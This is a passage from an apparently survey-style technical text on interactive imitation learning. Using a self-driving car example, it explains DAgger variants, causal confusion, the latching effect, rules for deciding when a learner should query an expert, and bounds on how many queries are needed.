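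Their algorithm, AggreVaTe (Aggregate Values to Imitate), collects costs instead of preferred actions. The car drives until a randomly chosen moment and tries some action, and then the expert takes over and finishes the drive. The system records the total cost from that moment on. It adds this to the earlier data, and it trains the next policy to choose actions with low costs. After many rounds the gap is at most

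H × (average extra cost of the best candidate's actions, if the expert finishes each drive).

μ no longer appears, because each mistake counts for what it actually costs. A harmless disagreement about lane position adds almost nothing, while going over the cliff adds a great deal.

This information takes more expert effort to collect, because AggreVaTe needs a completed drive to get the cost of a single action in a state, whereas one DAgger label gives the right action there. Somebody also has to know the costs, and our driver has never written hers down, so she would have to estimate them. Ross and Bagnell suggest that even a crude estimate, such as "driving off a cliff is very expensive", may help.

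AggreVaTe can also fail because it assumes the learner will drive the rest of the route as well as the expert would. Suppose one route takes the expert ten minutes along a narrow road between two cliffs, and a safe detour takes twenty. The recorded costs favour the narrow road. If no policy in the class can steer precisely enough to stay on it, the car will choose that road and eventually fall, even though it could have managed the detour. Ross and Bagnell describe this case.

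### When no candidate matches the expert

The argument for DAgger requires a no-regret algorithm, and follow-the-leader is one if the loss is strongly convex. A count of wrong actions is not even continuous, since a tiny change in a parameter can flip a decision from left to right. In *On Efficient Online Imitation Learning via Classification* (2022), Li and Zhang studied this count directly, without assuming that the expert's policy is in the class. A *proper* learner must pick a policy from the class in every round. They proved that for every horizon of at least three steps, there is a problem on which any proper learner's total regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so its average regret never goes to zero.

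A class of two policies, "always left" and "always right", shows how this can happen. Suppose that after a first turn to the left, the correct turn is to the right in every later state, and vice versa. Whichever policy the learner picks is then wrong at nearly every step of its own drive. But one of the two is correct in each state, so the better one in hindsight is wrong at most half the time. Choosing between them by coin toss before each drive doesn't help, because the learner still follows one policy for the whole drive.

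The learner can avoid this problem by tossing the coin at every step. Li and Zhang's framework, LOGGER, assigns a weight to each candidate policy and draws a new policy at each step of the drive. In the example, equal weights make the car wrong half the time, which is no worse than the best single policy in hindsight. In general, the loss is linear in the weights, so standard algorithms keep the total regret on the order of √N after N rounds.

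Low regret only means that the learner does about as well as the best policy in its class on the collected states. If even that policy is wrong half the time, the learner can have low regret and still drive badly. Switching policies at every step also brings back the kind of randomness that made SMILe's car fall off the track.

### Misleading cues in the demonstrations

Labels on the learner's own states can also correct a mistake about what caused the expert's actions. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a car whose camera can see a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes, so the light and the braking nearly always occur together in the recordings. The cloned car learns to brake when the light is on and ignores pedestrians. If the dashboard is hidden, the same network learns to use the view of the road to decide when to brake.

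This is *causal confusion*, in which the learner mistakes something that accompanies the expert's action for its cause. One sign of it is that extra information improves prediction but makes driving worse. de Haan and colleagues reproduce an example by Wang and colleagues, who trained a simulated car with and without a record of its own past positions. With the record, the car predicted held-out demonstrations better but drove only about half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4).

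The driver's labels show that the pedestrian, not the light, is the reason to brake. When the confused car approaches a crossing without braking, the light is off and she labels the state "brake". If the car has started braking for some other reason, it keeps braking because the light is on, and she labels the state "drive on". DAgger collects such examples without a targeted search, because a policy that relies on the light ends up in these situations.

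Demonstrations do contain some evidence against the false cue. The light is still off in the frame where the driver decides to brake, and still on when she decides to release the pedal. If she brakes 30 times in a 6,000-frame drive, a car that copies the light is wrong on about 60 frames, or 1%. That barely affects the average error, but a policy that fit every frame perfectly could not be copying the light. Enough data and a flexible enough network can therefore solve the problem in principle. When de Haan and colleagues added the previous action to the state in several simulated tasks, cloning sometimes needed many more demonstrations to do as well as it had without that input, and sometimes it failed completely with the amounts they tried.

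De Haan and colleagues also looked for a remedy that needed fewer expert queries than DAgger. They trained one network to work with any subset of its inputs hidden, so that each subset gave a different policy, and queried the expert where these policies disagreed most. The expert's answers showed which inputs to ignore. To earn similar rewards, DAgger needed hundreds of queries on MountainCar, where a weak car has to rock its way up a hill, and tens of thousands on Hopper, a one-legged robot, while the new method needed far fewer. On three Atari games, expert queries did not help, but running the policies and comparing their total rewards did. De Haan and colleagues suspect that agreement with the expert is an imperfect substitute for reward.

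Some later work avoids queries. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023) uses control over the starting state to identify and hide confusing inputs. On a pole-balancing task and a simulated arm, the resulting policy performed nearly as well as one trained after the researchers removed those inputs by hand.

Some kinds of question do not stop the learner from relying on false cues. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, describes experiments on three robot tasks in which a reward model trained on people's comparisons of trajectories still picked up false cues, even with large numbers of comparisons.

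### Experts who know more than the learner

The brake light gives the car too much information, but the car can also have too little, as when the driver hears a siren and the car can't. Researchers often give the expert more information than the learner on purpose. In an off-road racing system described by Kakade and Sun, the expert is a program with expensive sensors, while the learner has only cheap ones.

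The learner can sometimes infer the missing information from earlier events in the drive. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) shows why this goes wrong under cloning. In its simplest example, one of five levers is correct for the whole episode. The expert knows which one and nearly always pulls it. The learner sees only a signal after each pull that indicates, sometimes falsely, whether the lever was correct.

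A cloned learner reads the history as if the expert had produced it. Its belief that lever c is correct is proportional to the product, over all past pulls, of

P(the expert would pull this lever, if c is correct) × P(this signal, if c is correct).

Suppose the expert pulls the correct lever 95% of the time and the signal is false 30% of the time. The learner pulls lever 1 at random, and the signal reads "wrong". That alone should make lever 1 less than half as likely to be correct, relative to any other lever (0.3/0.7 ≈ 0.43). But the cloned learner treats its own pull as the expert's, and an expert would be 76 times as likely to pull lever 1 if it were correct than if another lever were (0.95/0.0125). Together, these factors make lever 1 about 33 times more likely, so the learner pulls it again and becomes still more certain. In such cases, Swamy and colleagues found that the cloned learner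 kept repeating its first choice and was right in only one episode in five, even after 2,000 pulls. This repetition is called the *latching effect*, and other researchers have seen it in cars that repeat their last steering or braking action. A more reliable expert can make it worse, because her actions are stronger evidence.

When the expert labels the learner's own states, the learner can find out that its past actions are not evidence of which lever is correct. The first factor then drops out of the product, leaving only the signals. In the experiments, the learner then matched the expert whenever the signals carried any information.

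Learners can also achieve this without querying the expert for labels. Swamy and colleagues proved similar guarantees for learners that practise in the environment and compare their trajectories with the demonstrations. In both cases the history must eventually reveal the hidden information, and the policy class must be able to use it. The guarantee for DAgger also depends on how hard it is to recover from early mistakes. The bound for cloning adds up the errors from every step, and on some problems early mistakes do that much damage.

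Swamy and colleagues also tested simulated running robots that did not know their target speed at the start. Giving the cloned policy a history of the last five steps made it perform worse. DAgger did not decline sharply, and with history it eventually predicted the expert's actions better. Each method was run four times, and the evidence that history harms cloning is clearer than the evidence that it improves DAgger's returns.

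If the driver reacts to a siren that leaves no later trace in what the car can observe, the car can't infer the siren from its history, however long. Her labels also reflect what she knows. She doesn't need to slow down and listen for a siren she can already hear, so a car that copies her labels won't learn to do so.

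## Which states should the learner ask about?

DAgger asks the driver to label all 6,000 states of a ten-minute drive. Most of them show the car in the middle of an empty lane, doing roughly what she would have done. A learner that can ask only a limited number of questions should ask about the states where her answer would change its behaviour, but it has to choose them before it gets the answer. Most practical rules therefore compute a score for each state from information the learner already has, and query the expert when the score passes a threshold. In several of the methods below, the expert also takes over the controls when the score passes the threshold, which affects how much effort a question takes her.

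### Predicted disagreement

SafeDAgger, which Zhang and Cho (2016), in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, introduced, trains a second network to predict whether the learner's action would differ much from the expert's. It counts a state as unsafe if

(learner's steering − expert's steering)² > τ.

Steering ranged from −1 to 1 and τ was 0.0025, so a state counted as unsafe if the learner's steering differed from the expert's by more than 0.05. Zhang and Cho chose this value because it put roughly 20% of the first training examples in the unsafe class. The classifier learns from states that the expert has already labelled, including some that the learner did not train on. The learner drives while the classifier classifies the state as safe. Otherwise the expert takes over, and only the states classified as unsafe are added to the training data. Both networks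 then train again, because the learner makes mistakes in different states as it improves.

In a racing simulator with other traffic, the expert was a program with access to the other cars' positions, while the learner saw only a camera image. SafeDAgger and DAgger added the same number of new examples, 70,000 over three rounds. SafeDAgger used the flagged states and DAgger drew at random from a much larger labelled pool, so the experiment in effect compared flagging with random choice. SafeDAgger's policy improved faster and drove perfectly on the test tracks after the third round.

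Like DAgger, the rule treats harmless and dangerous disagreements alike, so a single τ is too strict on a wide road or too lax beside a wall. Zhang and Cho also left braking out of the measure, so a car that steered straight at a pedestrian without slowing down could have counted as safe. Biré, Kobanda and colleagues (2024) point out in *Efficient Active Imitation Learning with Random Network Distillation* that human experts may act differently in the same state from one day to the next, which makes any comparison of actions noisy.

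### Disagreement among the learner's own networks

Another approach is to train several networks on the same data from different random starting points. The networks learn to give similar actions where there are plenty of labels, but their actions can differ elsewhere. The variance of their actions is therefore a rough measure of how poorly the data covers a state.

Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), in *EnsembleDAgger*, called this variance the learner's *doubt*. Their rule lets the learner act only if

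variance of the networks' actions ≤ χ, and (average network action − expert's action)² ≤ τ.

The second condition requires the expert's action at every step. Menda and colleagues wanted to keep the system safe during training rather than ask the expert fewer questions, and they labelled every state. The first condition needs no answer from the expert, so later researchers could use it to decide when to ask.

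Menda and colleagues compared the two conditions on a pendulum, with each set to let the learner act in the same share of the state space. The doubt condition let it act around the labelled states, while the other let it act in scattered regions, including some dangerous states where it agreed with the expert only by chance. On HalfCheetah, the simulated runner from the earlier experiments, the doubt condition also trained a better learner for the same loss of performance during training.

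The rule treats familiar states as safe. Menda and colleagues concede that this assumption fails when the expert must often pass close to danger, and that they offer no method for setting χ and τ.

### Novelty, risk and a budget

Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, addressed both problems. They kept ensemble variance as a score for novelty and added one for risk:

risk = 1 − Q(state, action),

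where Q estimates the chance that the learner will reach its goal from here, with a discount for goals that lie further off. When a robot has to thread a ring over a peg, every demonstration passes through the moment of placing it. The state is familiar, but a small error there ruins the attempt. The robot requests help if either score is above its threshold.

The user sets the thresholds indirectly, by choosing α, the share of steps at which the robot may request help. Each threshold is the score that only a fraction α of the visited states exceed. At α = 0.01, the robot asks about the most novel 1% of states and the riskiest 1%.

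On the simulated peg task, ThriftyDAgger's policy succeeded in 73 of 100 trials without help, compared with 57 for a policy trained with interventions that the human timed and 24 for SafeDAgger's. Dropping either the novelty or the risk score reduced ThriftyDAgger's result to 49. These scores are now mainly of historical interest. Part of ThriftyDAgger's advantage may come from more data. It was slow to hand control back, so in successful training episodes the human supplied about 44 actions, compared with about 20 under each of the other two methods. The budget limits how often the robot interrupts but not how many labels the human provides. The robot asked for help at 1.9% of steps, since either score could trigger a request, but the human took about 42% of the actions.

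The risk score also needs a signal for when the goal has been reached. A commute has an obvious goal, but arriving on time doesn't show that the car drove safely, since it could have endangered cyclists on the way.

Fixed thresholds and fixed quotas both adapt poorly as the learner improves. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, show this with a simulated car and a fixed limit on ensemble variance. Under this rule, the car did not ask for help when the vehicle in front suddenly turned right, but later asked on a curve it could already handle. Cai and colleagues instead trained a score towards +1 for learner actions that differ clearly from the expert's and −1 for the expert's own. They then passed the score back to earlier states so that the car could ask before making a mistake. The car asks less often as its actions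 become closer to the expert's. They report a 40% improvement over ThriftyDAgger in takeover cost and learning efficiency.

*ASkDAgger* (Luijkx, Ajanovic and Ferranti, 2025) adjusts the threshold at which the learner asks the expert, so as to maintain a chosen target during training. The target can be the share of failures on which the learner asks, the share of successes on which it doesn't ask, or a minimum success rate.

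A more recent comparison suggests that false alarms remain a problem. In *Reward-DAgger*, Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık (2026) trained a robot arm on four real tasks, such as stacking blocks. ThriftyDAgger often interrupted runs that were going well, as did Diff-DAgger, which measures uncertainty from the policy's own training loss. Their method instead used a general-purpose model to estimate task progress from video, and called the human when progress fell sharply or stalled. After two rounds, the arm's average success rate rose from 49% to 64%, compared with 53% for ThriftyDAgger and 55% for Diff-DAgger. With 20 trials per task, those differences are uncertain. The rule also reacts only after something has gone wrong, which is acceptable when an arm drops a block, but a car would have to ask sooner.

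### Distance from the labelled states

Novelty can also be measured without a neural network. *Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction* (Firouzkouhi, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann, 2025) presents CRSAIL, which scores a state by its distance to the K-th nearest state that the expert has labelled, with K = 5 in the main experiments. Using the fifth neighbour prevents one stray label from making a whole region count as covered. After its run, the learner sends the expert every state whose distance exceeds a threshold R, so nobody has to take over during the run.

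The threshold comes from *conformal prediction*, a family of methods that set a cut-off by ranking the scores of earlier cases:

1. Train a first policy by behaviour cloning.
2. Let it act for several episodes, and measure the distance from each visited state to its fifth-nearest labelled state. This requires no answers from the expert.
3. Sort the N distances from smallest to largest and take the one at position (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as R.

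With 999 visited states and α = 0.93, R is the 70th smallest distance. Barring ties, the other 929 states have larger distances, so at first the learner asks about roughly 93% of the states it visits. As labels accumulate, more states have five labelled neighbours within R, so the learner asks less often. Firouzkouhi and colleagues set R only once, because recalculating it for each new policy would keep the share of queried states roughly constant.

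If new states were statistically interchangeable with the calibration states, each would exceed R with probability at most α. Firouzkouhi and colleagues acknowledge that they are not, since the policy changes and each state depends on the one before. Even if they were, setting α to 0.93 would only limit the learner to asking about 93% of states, which would save very little. In practice, the user chooses α by experiment. On one task, every run reached expert level when α was 0.91 or higher, while some runs failed at most lower values.

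The experiments covered three simulated tasks: balancing a double pendulum, pushing a cylinder with a robot arm (Pusher), and hopping on one leg (Hopper). The experts were trained programs. The table gives each method's total queries as a percentage of DAgger's, averaged over 25 runs.

| Task | EnsembleDAgger | ThriftyDAgger | CRSAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double pendulum | 10.0% | 9.8% | 3.4% |
| Pusher | 54.2% | 64.5% | 28.3% |
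| Hopper | 86.2% | 27.6% | 36.7% |

The headline saving of "up to 96%" comes from the double pendulum task and is measured against DAgger labelling every step throughout training. Much of that saving comes after the task has been learned. Starting from 1,000 labelled states, DAgger needed about 1,900 queries to reach 95% of the expert's score, while ThriftyDAgger needed 175 and CRSAIL 164, so CRSAIL had hardly any advantage over ThriftyDAgger up to that point. By the end of training, ThriftyDAgger had made 1,843 queries and CRSAIL only 254, which suggests that on this task CRSAIL saved more by limiting queries after the task was learned than by choosing better states.

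On Hopper, CRSAIL made more expert queries than ThriftyDAgger. The expert usually falls after a few hops, so a state close to the expert's data may still lead to a fall. The experiments on the three tasks did not include a learner that queried the same number of states at random, so it is unclear how much any rule that queries sparingly would have saved.

Distance is also hard to define for richer inputs. A state in Pusher, the largest of the three tasks, is only 23 numbers. In a camera image, a passing cloud can change thousands of pixels, while a distant child may change only a few dozen. Cai and colleagues note that nearest-neighbour measures work poorly on such inputs.

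Biré and colleagues use a learned novelty score to decide when to ask the expert. They fix one network with random weights and train a second to reproduce its outputs on the labelled states. The second network's error serves as the score, since it stays high on unfamiliar inputs. In a racing game, this method queried a simulated expert 368 times, compared with 2,785 for EnsembleDAgger, and the resulting policies completed a similar share of their laps (94% and 95%). However, random variation can inflate the score. For example, an advertising screen that never shows the same picture twice might keep looking new.

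*SAFARI* (Di Palo and Johns, 2020) also measures familiarity, but for the states that a learned model predicts the robot will reach next. The robot can then stop before it reaches an unfamiliar state.

### Two rules, two different questions

Suppose the car has just finished a drive and can ask about one of three states.

At a traffic island, the driver sometimes passes on the left and sometimes on the right, and the data contains many examples of both. Five networks steer −5, −5, 5, 5 and 5 degrees there, a variance of 24. None of the recordings include a snow-covered road, and there the networks steer −0.2, −0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0.2 degrees, a variance of 0.02. The car has often driven between two parked lorries, but it has little room for error there.

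| State | Ensemble variance | Distance to fifth-nearest label | Estimated risk of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic island | 24 | 0.3 | 0.05 |
| Snow | 0.02 | 2.4 | 0.02 |
| Parked lorries | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.20 |

Ensemble variance selects the island, distance selects the snow, and the risk score selects the lorries. If the driver answers "left" at the island, she adds one more example to data that already contain both choices, and the networks may still disagree as much as before. If she answers "slow down" on the snow, the car learns a response that none of its networks had. The low risk estimate for snow is unreliable because the network that produces it was never trained on snow. Hoque and colleagues therefore advise trusting the risk score only near states it was trained on.

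Selecting questions by distance is not always better than selecting them by variance. If the unfamiliar feature were fresh road paint instead of snow, selecting by distance would waste a question. And if the networks disagreed at a junction because they had only two examples of it, selecting by variance would produce a useful question.

### Why uncertainty sampling can fail

*Uncertainty sampling* means querying the inputs on which a model is least certain. It is a standard method in active learning, the wider study of how a learner should choose examples to label, and it often works. It had the best record against random choice of all the methods tested in *A Benchmark and Comparison of Active Learning for Logistic Regression* (2016). *An Expanded Benchmark that Rediscovers and Affirms the Edge of Uncertainty Sampling* (2023) supports its use on tabular data. It has been less successful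 with large networks that work on images or have to handle unfamiliar inputs.

The traffic island is an example of an outlier problem, in which some inputs stay uncertain however many labels the learner collects. Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues (2021), in *Mind Your Outliers!*, tested active learning on questions about pictures, with five models and four datasets. A wide range of methods failed to beat random choice. They kept selecting groups of questions the models could not learn to answer, such as those that required reading text in the image or knowing outside facts. With fewer such questions in the pool, the methods became much more efficient. For the car, the equivalent might be moments when the driver reacts to a siren that the car cannot detect.

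SafeDAgger can have the same problem, because the learner keeps deviating from an expert it cannot predict. A distance rule stops asking about an area once it has enough labels there, whether or not the learner has learned from them, but it still asks about rare states that may never recur. *When and What to Teach* addresses the problem for web agents by using past outcomes to estimate whether the teacher can solve the current kind of failure.

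Near-duplicates also waste questions. At ten frames a second, four seconds of approaching the island produce 40 almost identical states with similar scores, and a learner with 20 questions could use all of them on these states. *A Lagrangian Duality Approach to Active Learning* (2022) shows this by adding copies of images to a dataset. A rule that used only uncertainty selected several copies of the same image in one batch, while a method that took one image from each cluster was more robust.

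CRSAIL avoids duplicates between drives but not within one. It compares the whole drive with the labels that existed beforehand, so 40 frames of snow would all exceed the threshold and go to the expert driver for labeling. SafeDAgger and ThriftyDAgger also collect runs of similar states while the expert is in control, although those runs show how the expert gets out of trouble.

The snow illustrates overconfidence. Networks trained on the same recordings share the same gaps, so they can agree on a wrong answer. Dale, Li and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *When Active Learning Fails, Uncalibrated Out of Distribution Uncertainty Quantification Might Be the Problem*, using models that predict properties of materials. When they trained a model on compounds without fluorine and tested it on compounds with fluorine, its average error in predicting formation energy rose about thirtyfold,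 from 0.036 to 1.09. Adjusting the uncertainty estimates to match the errors on familiar compounds did not make them reliable on the new ones. Choosing queries by the adjusted estimates generally saved no data compared with choosing at random.

This matters for the car because the states it most needs to ask about are often unfamiliar. SafeDAgger's classifier can't guarantee protection, since it is also a network with the same gaps. CRSAIL is less exposed to this problem because its score doesn't depend on any prediction.

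### Hsu's two kinds of query

Hsu designed a method in 2019 to avoid all three problems. It combines a test of the learner's current action with a search for representative states in the learner's past experience. Both use φ(s), a compressed description of each state. This description comes from an autoencoder, a network that learns to reduce its input to a few numbers and rebuild the input from them.

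The test of the current action uses a *discriminator*, D. This network receives equal numbers of state-action pairs from the expert and the learner and learns to tell them apart, with high values meaning "like the expert". An ideal discriminator would give

D = p(expert) / [p(expert) + p(learner)],

where each p is how often that party produces the pair. A pair that is 19 times as common in the learner's data as in the expert's scores 1/20, or 0.05. If D falls below a threshold τ, the agent asks the expert for the best action and carries that out instead. Hsu suggests setting τ so that it covers, for example, the lowest 5% of scores. The discriminator also supplies the reward for training the policy, which earns more for actions that resemble the expert's.

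SafeDAgger's classifier needs the learner's and the expert's actions in the same state, whereas the discriminator can compare separate sets of learner and expert data. However, a low score from the discriminator may mean either that the learner chose a bad action or that it chose a good one in a state the expert rarely visits.

The search for representative states uses the *successor representation*, which describes a state by where the agent is likely to go from it:

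ψ(s) = the average of φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …, starting from s₀ = s.

The discount γ is below 1, so later states count less. At γ = 0.9, a state ten steps ahead counts about 35% as much as the present one. Two points on opposite sides of a motorway barrier may be four metres apart and look alike, but their successor representations differ because traffic on each side heads to a different town. The agent learns ψ from its own transitions by adjusting ψ(s) towards φ(s) + γψ(s′), where s′ is the next state.

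The method periodically groups the stored states into clusters with similar ψ and queries the expert for the best action at the centre of each cluster. Hsu calls these centres landmarks and argues that they matter more than other states for learning long-term value. The approach adapts an idea from *Active Learning for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017), which found that uncertainty-based methods suffer from correlated batches and instead selects a small set of examples to represent the whole pool.

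Clustering is a sensible way to handle near-duplicates, since 40 frames at the island would probably fall into one group and produce one question. It also relies less on the policy's confidence, and a single unusual state is unlikely to become a centre. But the agent may not need help at the centre of a well-connected region. In a building, the clusters would tend to be rooms, while the difficult place might be the doorway between them. The clustering step also doesn't use earlier answers, so a later round may choose landmarks close to the old ones.

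The discriminator test has a related problem. If τ always covers the lowest 5% of scores, the agent keeps asking about roughly 5% of its steps even after it matches the expert. For the commuting car, that would be 300 questions a drive. Taken literally, the printed algorithm would also train the discriminator to treat some of the expert's own actions as the learner's, because it puts the answers to these questions in the learner's store of experience and adds only the landmark answers to the expert data.

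The evidence for the method is thin. Hsu's abstract describes requests for comments, but the algorithm requests actions. The abstract also mentions robotic control tasks, but the experiments cover only a 10 × 10 maze and the Car Racing video game, both with simulated experts. The maze learner started with one expert trajectory. The baselines were random queries and queries based on uncertainty about the value of actions, calculated from ten parallel estimates. Hsu reports that the method beat both, but gives the results only as curves.

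Hsu sets out to show that the discriminator learns a safety rule with fewer queries than SafeDAgger's classifier, but leaves SafeDAgger out of the comparison. Hsu also describes no experiment that tests either kind of query alone, so the source of the improvement is unclear. Hsu states in the abstract that the method learns to avoid unsafe states, but reports no count of visits to them in either task. The discriminator measures resemblance to the expert, and Hsu does not test whether that kept the car on the road during training.

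## How few questions can be enough in theory?

Suppose the driver brakes whenever the gap to the vehicle in front falls below some fixed distance between 0 and 100 metres, and the car has to learn that distance well enough to be wrong in at most 0.1% of situations. If all gaps are equally common, the car must locate the threshold to within 10 centimetres. If the driver labels whatever gaps traffic produces, the car needs roughly 1,000 labels. If the car can choose which gaps to ask about, it starts with 50 metres. The driver answers "brake", so the threshold is higher, and the car asks about 75 metres next. Each answer halves the remaining range, so ten answers narrow it to less than 10 centimetres.

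To reach an error rate of ε, a learner needs about 1/ε labels if the inputs are picked at random and about log(1/ε) if it chooses them itself. *Active Imitation Learning* (Judah, Fern and colleagues, 2014) describes a rule that extends this beyond thresholds. The learner looks at unlabelled inputs one at a time and asks about an input only if two candidates that fit all earlier answers disagree on it. The number of questions stays near log(1/ε) as long as the region where candidates disagree shrinks steadily as they become more accurate.

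### When the saving disappears

Now suppose the driver slows down only on one short stretch of road, 0.1% of the route, and the car doesn't know where it is. Each "no" rules out only a sliver of the route, so the car may need about 1,000 questions before it gets its first "yes". After that, binary search finds both ends quickly. *Active Learning of General Halfspaces* (2025) has a bound with the same two parts, for rules that split a d-dimensional space with a flat boundary. The paper's learner can make up its own inputs, and up to logarithmic factors it needs

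min(1/p, 1/ε) + d × (a power of log(1/ε))

questions, where p is the share of inputs on the smaller side. The search for a rare case costs 1/p, and only the refinement afterwards is cheap.

The number of questions that search takes helps reconcile two results that seem to conflict. Judah and colleagues cite lower bounds showing that no active method beats labeling randomly chosen examples on every problem. *Activized Learning* (Hanneke, 2012) proved that, without noise, any passive method can be turned into an active one that needs fewer labels for every nontrivial rule once the required accuracy is high enough. That threshold depends on the rule. In the hidden-stretch example, the active method starts saving labels only after the car has found the stretch.

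Noise in the expert's answers is a separate obstacle. *Near-Polynomially Competitive Active Logistic Regression* (2025) gives an example with random answers in which binary search with repeated questions still needs exponentially fewer labels than passive learning. But the number of repetitions can be large. If the driver says "brake" 60% of the time in some situation, it takes about 130 independent answers to identify her more likely answer with 99% confidence. At 51%, it takes about 13,500. Asking her 130 times about the same picture wouldn't help, because she would remember what she said.

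One remedy is to let the learner decline to predict, for a fixed penalty. *Efficient Active Learning with Abstention* (2022) shows that this restores the exponential reduction in questions, and that the learner declines only where the two answers are almost equally likely. That would stop the car from asking endlessly about a traffic island the driver passes on either side. But a moving car can't decline to steer, so it would need a safe way to stop or hand over control.

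If no candidate matches the expert exactly, the saving is usually smaller. Hanneke (2025) proved in *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better than Passive Learning* that every class still benefits. The main term in the number of questions is proportional to the passive count multiplied by the best candidate's error rate. If that candidate is wrong 5% of the time, the main term falls twentyfold, up to a constant factor. Earlier general bounds contained an extra factor that could cancel the gain.

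### From single labels to whole drives

These results assume that unlabelled inputs from the situations that matter are easy to get. In imitation, those are the states the expert visits, and the learner can't sample them without having the expert perform the task. Sampling states at random can waste most of the questions. Judah and colleagues give the example of a bicycle that is already falling, where the expert's answer is useless because no action helps.

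Their solution, *active forward training*, takes the unlabelled states from a simulator. The learner applies an ordinary active-learning method to the starting states to learn a policy for step 1. It then simulates that policy to collect states at step 2, learns a policy for those, and continues this way to the last step. The expert is needed only to label states. With H steps and at most one point of reward per step, an error rate of ε/H² at every step keeps the total loss below ε.

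For a single policy that works at every step, Judah and colleagues propose RAIL (Reduction-based Active Imitation Learning). Each of its H rounds simulates the previous policy and actively learns a new one on the states that policy visits. All policies share the same starting states, so the first round teaches the learner the expert's first action. The second round therefore sees mostly the right states at step 2, and agreement with the expert spreads forward one step per round. In favourable classes, RAIL needs about

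H × log(H³/ε)

questions, compared with H³/ε labels under the best bound for demonstrations at the time. For a 100-step drive and a permitted loss of one point, that is about 2,000 against a million, ignoring constants.

The newer cloning bound by Foster and colleagues narrows this gap. With shared parameters and a reward at every step, cloning needs about H/ε drives of H steps each, so the million becomes 10,000 (again ignoring constants and the size of the policy class). RAIL still has the smaller bound because it depends on ε only logarithmically. Labeling random states from the learner's own drives, as Li and Zhang's algorithm Stagger does, doesn't give this logarithmic dependence.

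RAIL can also need H times as many labels as learning from demonstrations if choosing the questions saves nothing in any round. Judah and colleagues left open whether one algorithm could avoid this increase and still achieve the exponential saving in good cases.

### Asking only when the answer is too close to call

RAIL's analysis assumes an expert who always gives the same answer in the same state. *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023) drops that assumption. Its expert answers randomly, with fixed probabilities in each state, and the learner tries to match her most likely action. In *selective sampling*, states arrive one at a time and the learner must decide whether to ask the expert about each one.

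The *margin* of a state is the probability of the expert's most likely action minus that of the second most likely. Suppose the driver either brakes or coasts. If she brakes 90% of the time when a ball rolls into the road, the margin is 0.8. If she brakes for a late amber light 52% of the time, it is 0.04.

With two possible actions, the algorithm works like this:

1. An *online regression oracle* predicts the probabilities of the expert's answers. Any no-regret method that updates after each answer will do.
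2. The learner takes the action with the higher predicted probability.
3. It computes Δ, the most by which the prediction could differ here from any model that still fits the earlier answers.
4. It asks the expert only if the predicted margin is no larger than Δ.

Suppose the oracle predicts a 65% chance of braking, a margin of 0.3. If Δ is 0.2, the true margin is between 0.1 and 0.5 in favour of braking, so braking is the more likely action. If Δ is 0.4, coasting might be more likely, so the car asks the expert. With high probability, the expert's true model is among those that still fit, so the car chooses her most likely action whenever it doesn't ask.

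The number of questions also depends on the *eluder dimension*, E, of the class of models. E is the length of the longest sequence of states in which, for each state, some model in the class nearly matches the truth on all the earlier states but is clearly wrong on that state.

Suppose the driver's tendency to brake is a weighted sum of her speed and the gap ahead, with two unknown weights. Two suitably different states determine both weights, so there is little left to learn from a third, and E is about 2. Now suppose there are 1,000 junctions and 1,001 models: one in which she never stops, and one for each junction in which she stops only there. If she never stops, then even after observing her at 999 junctions, the learner can't rule out the model in which she stops at the last one. E is therefore 1,000, although the logarithm of the number of models is only about 7.

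For any margin level m, the number of questions is at most about

(number of states with margin below m) + E × log|F| / m²,

where |F| is the number of models, and constants and some logarithmic factors are left out. In a state with a clear margin, the car asks only while Δ is still large, and the eluder dimension limits how often that can happen. If every margin is at least 0.5 and log|F| is 7, the formula gives 56 questions for E = 2 and 28,000 for E = 1,000. Neither figure grows with the number of states the car sees, apart from the omitted logarithms.

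Some dependence on E is unavoidable for certain classes of models. Sekhari and colleagues constructed a class of about 1,000 models where any learner that asks fewer than 1,000 questions across a million states makes at least about 1,000 extra mistakes on some problem. Their general lower bound uses a related quantity, the star number, which has the same order as the eluder dimension for many common classes. If the states are independent random draws, a smaller quantity can replace E.

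### Whose doubtful states count

For imitation, Sekhari and colleagues run a copy of this procedure for each step of the drive and call the result RAVIOLI. Its number of questions is at most about

H × (number of low-margin states on the ideal drives) + (H / m²) × (E × log|F|, summed over the steps).

In an ideal drive, every action is the one the expert is most likely to take. Such a drive is free of her random slips, but it needn't be optimal for the task.

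A direct extension of DAgger's analysis would instead count low-margin states on the learner's drives. The guarantee would be useful only if the expert driver were confident wherever the car might end up, including in a skid. Sekhari and colleagues consider this unrealistic, since people drive confidently in familiar situations but may not know what to do in an emergency they have never faced.

The solution, as in the analysis of cloning, is to look at the first disagreement, which happens in a state on the ideal drive. If the margin there is clear, a wrong action means the oracle's prediction was far off, which can happen only a limited number of times. After leaving the ideal drive, the car may pass through states where the driver is unsure and ask about each one, but this adds at most H questions each time it leaves.

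The bound can still allow a great many questions, so it is more useful for showing when the questions stop than for planning how many to budget for. If every ideal drive contains one state where the driver is evenly split, such as the traffic island, the low-margin term alone equals the total number of steps driven. The bound then allows a question at every step, even if it makes no difference which side of the island she takes. If the margins are clear throughout, the earlier figures (E = 2, m = 0.5 and log|F| = 7) give 560,000 questions for a 100-step task, as many labels as 5,600 complete drives.

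Noise can also make demonstrations much less useful. Sekhari and colleagues constructed a problem in which a learner with only noisy demonstrations needs on the order of 2^H of them, even though the expert's margin is always at least 1/4. If the expert takes the intended action 62.5% of the time, she gets through 30 steps without a slip about once in 1.3 million drives, so recordings rarely show where the ideal drive leads. An interactive learner can ask about the first step repeatedly until the intended action is clear, then move on to the second. The much milder bounds of Foster and colleagues for random experts are consistent with this result, because their learner only has to do as well as the expert does with her slips included.

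### An expert who only compares

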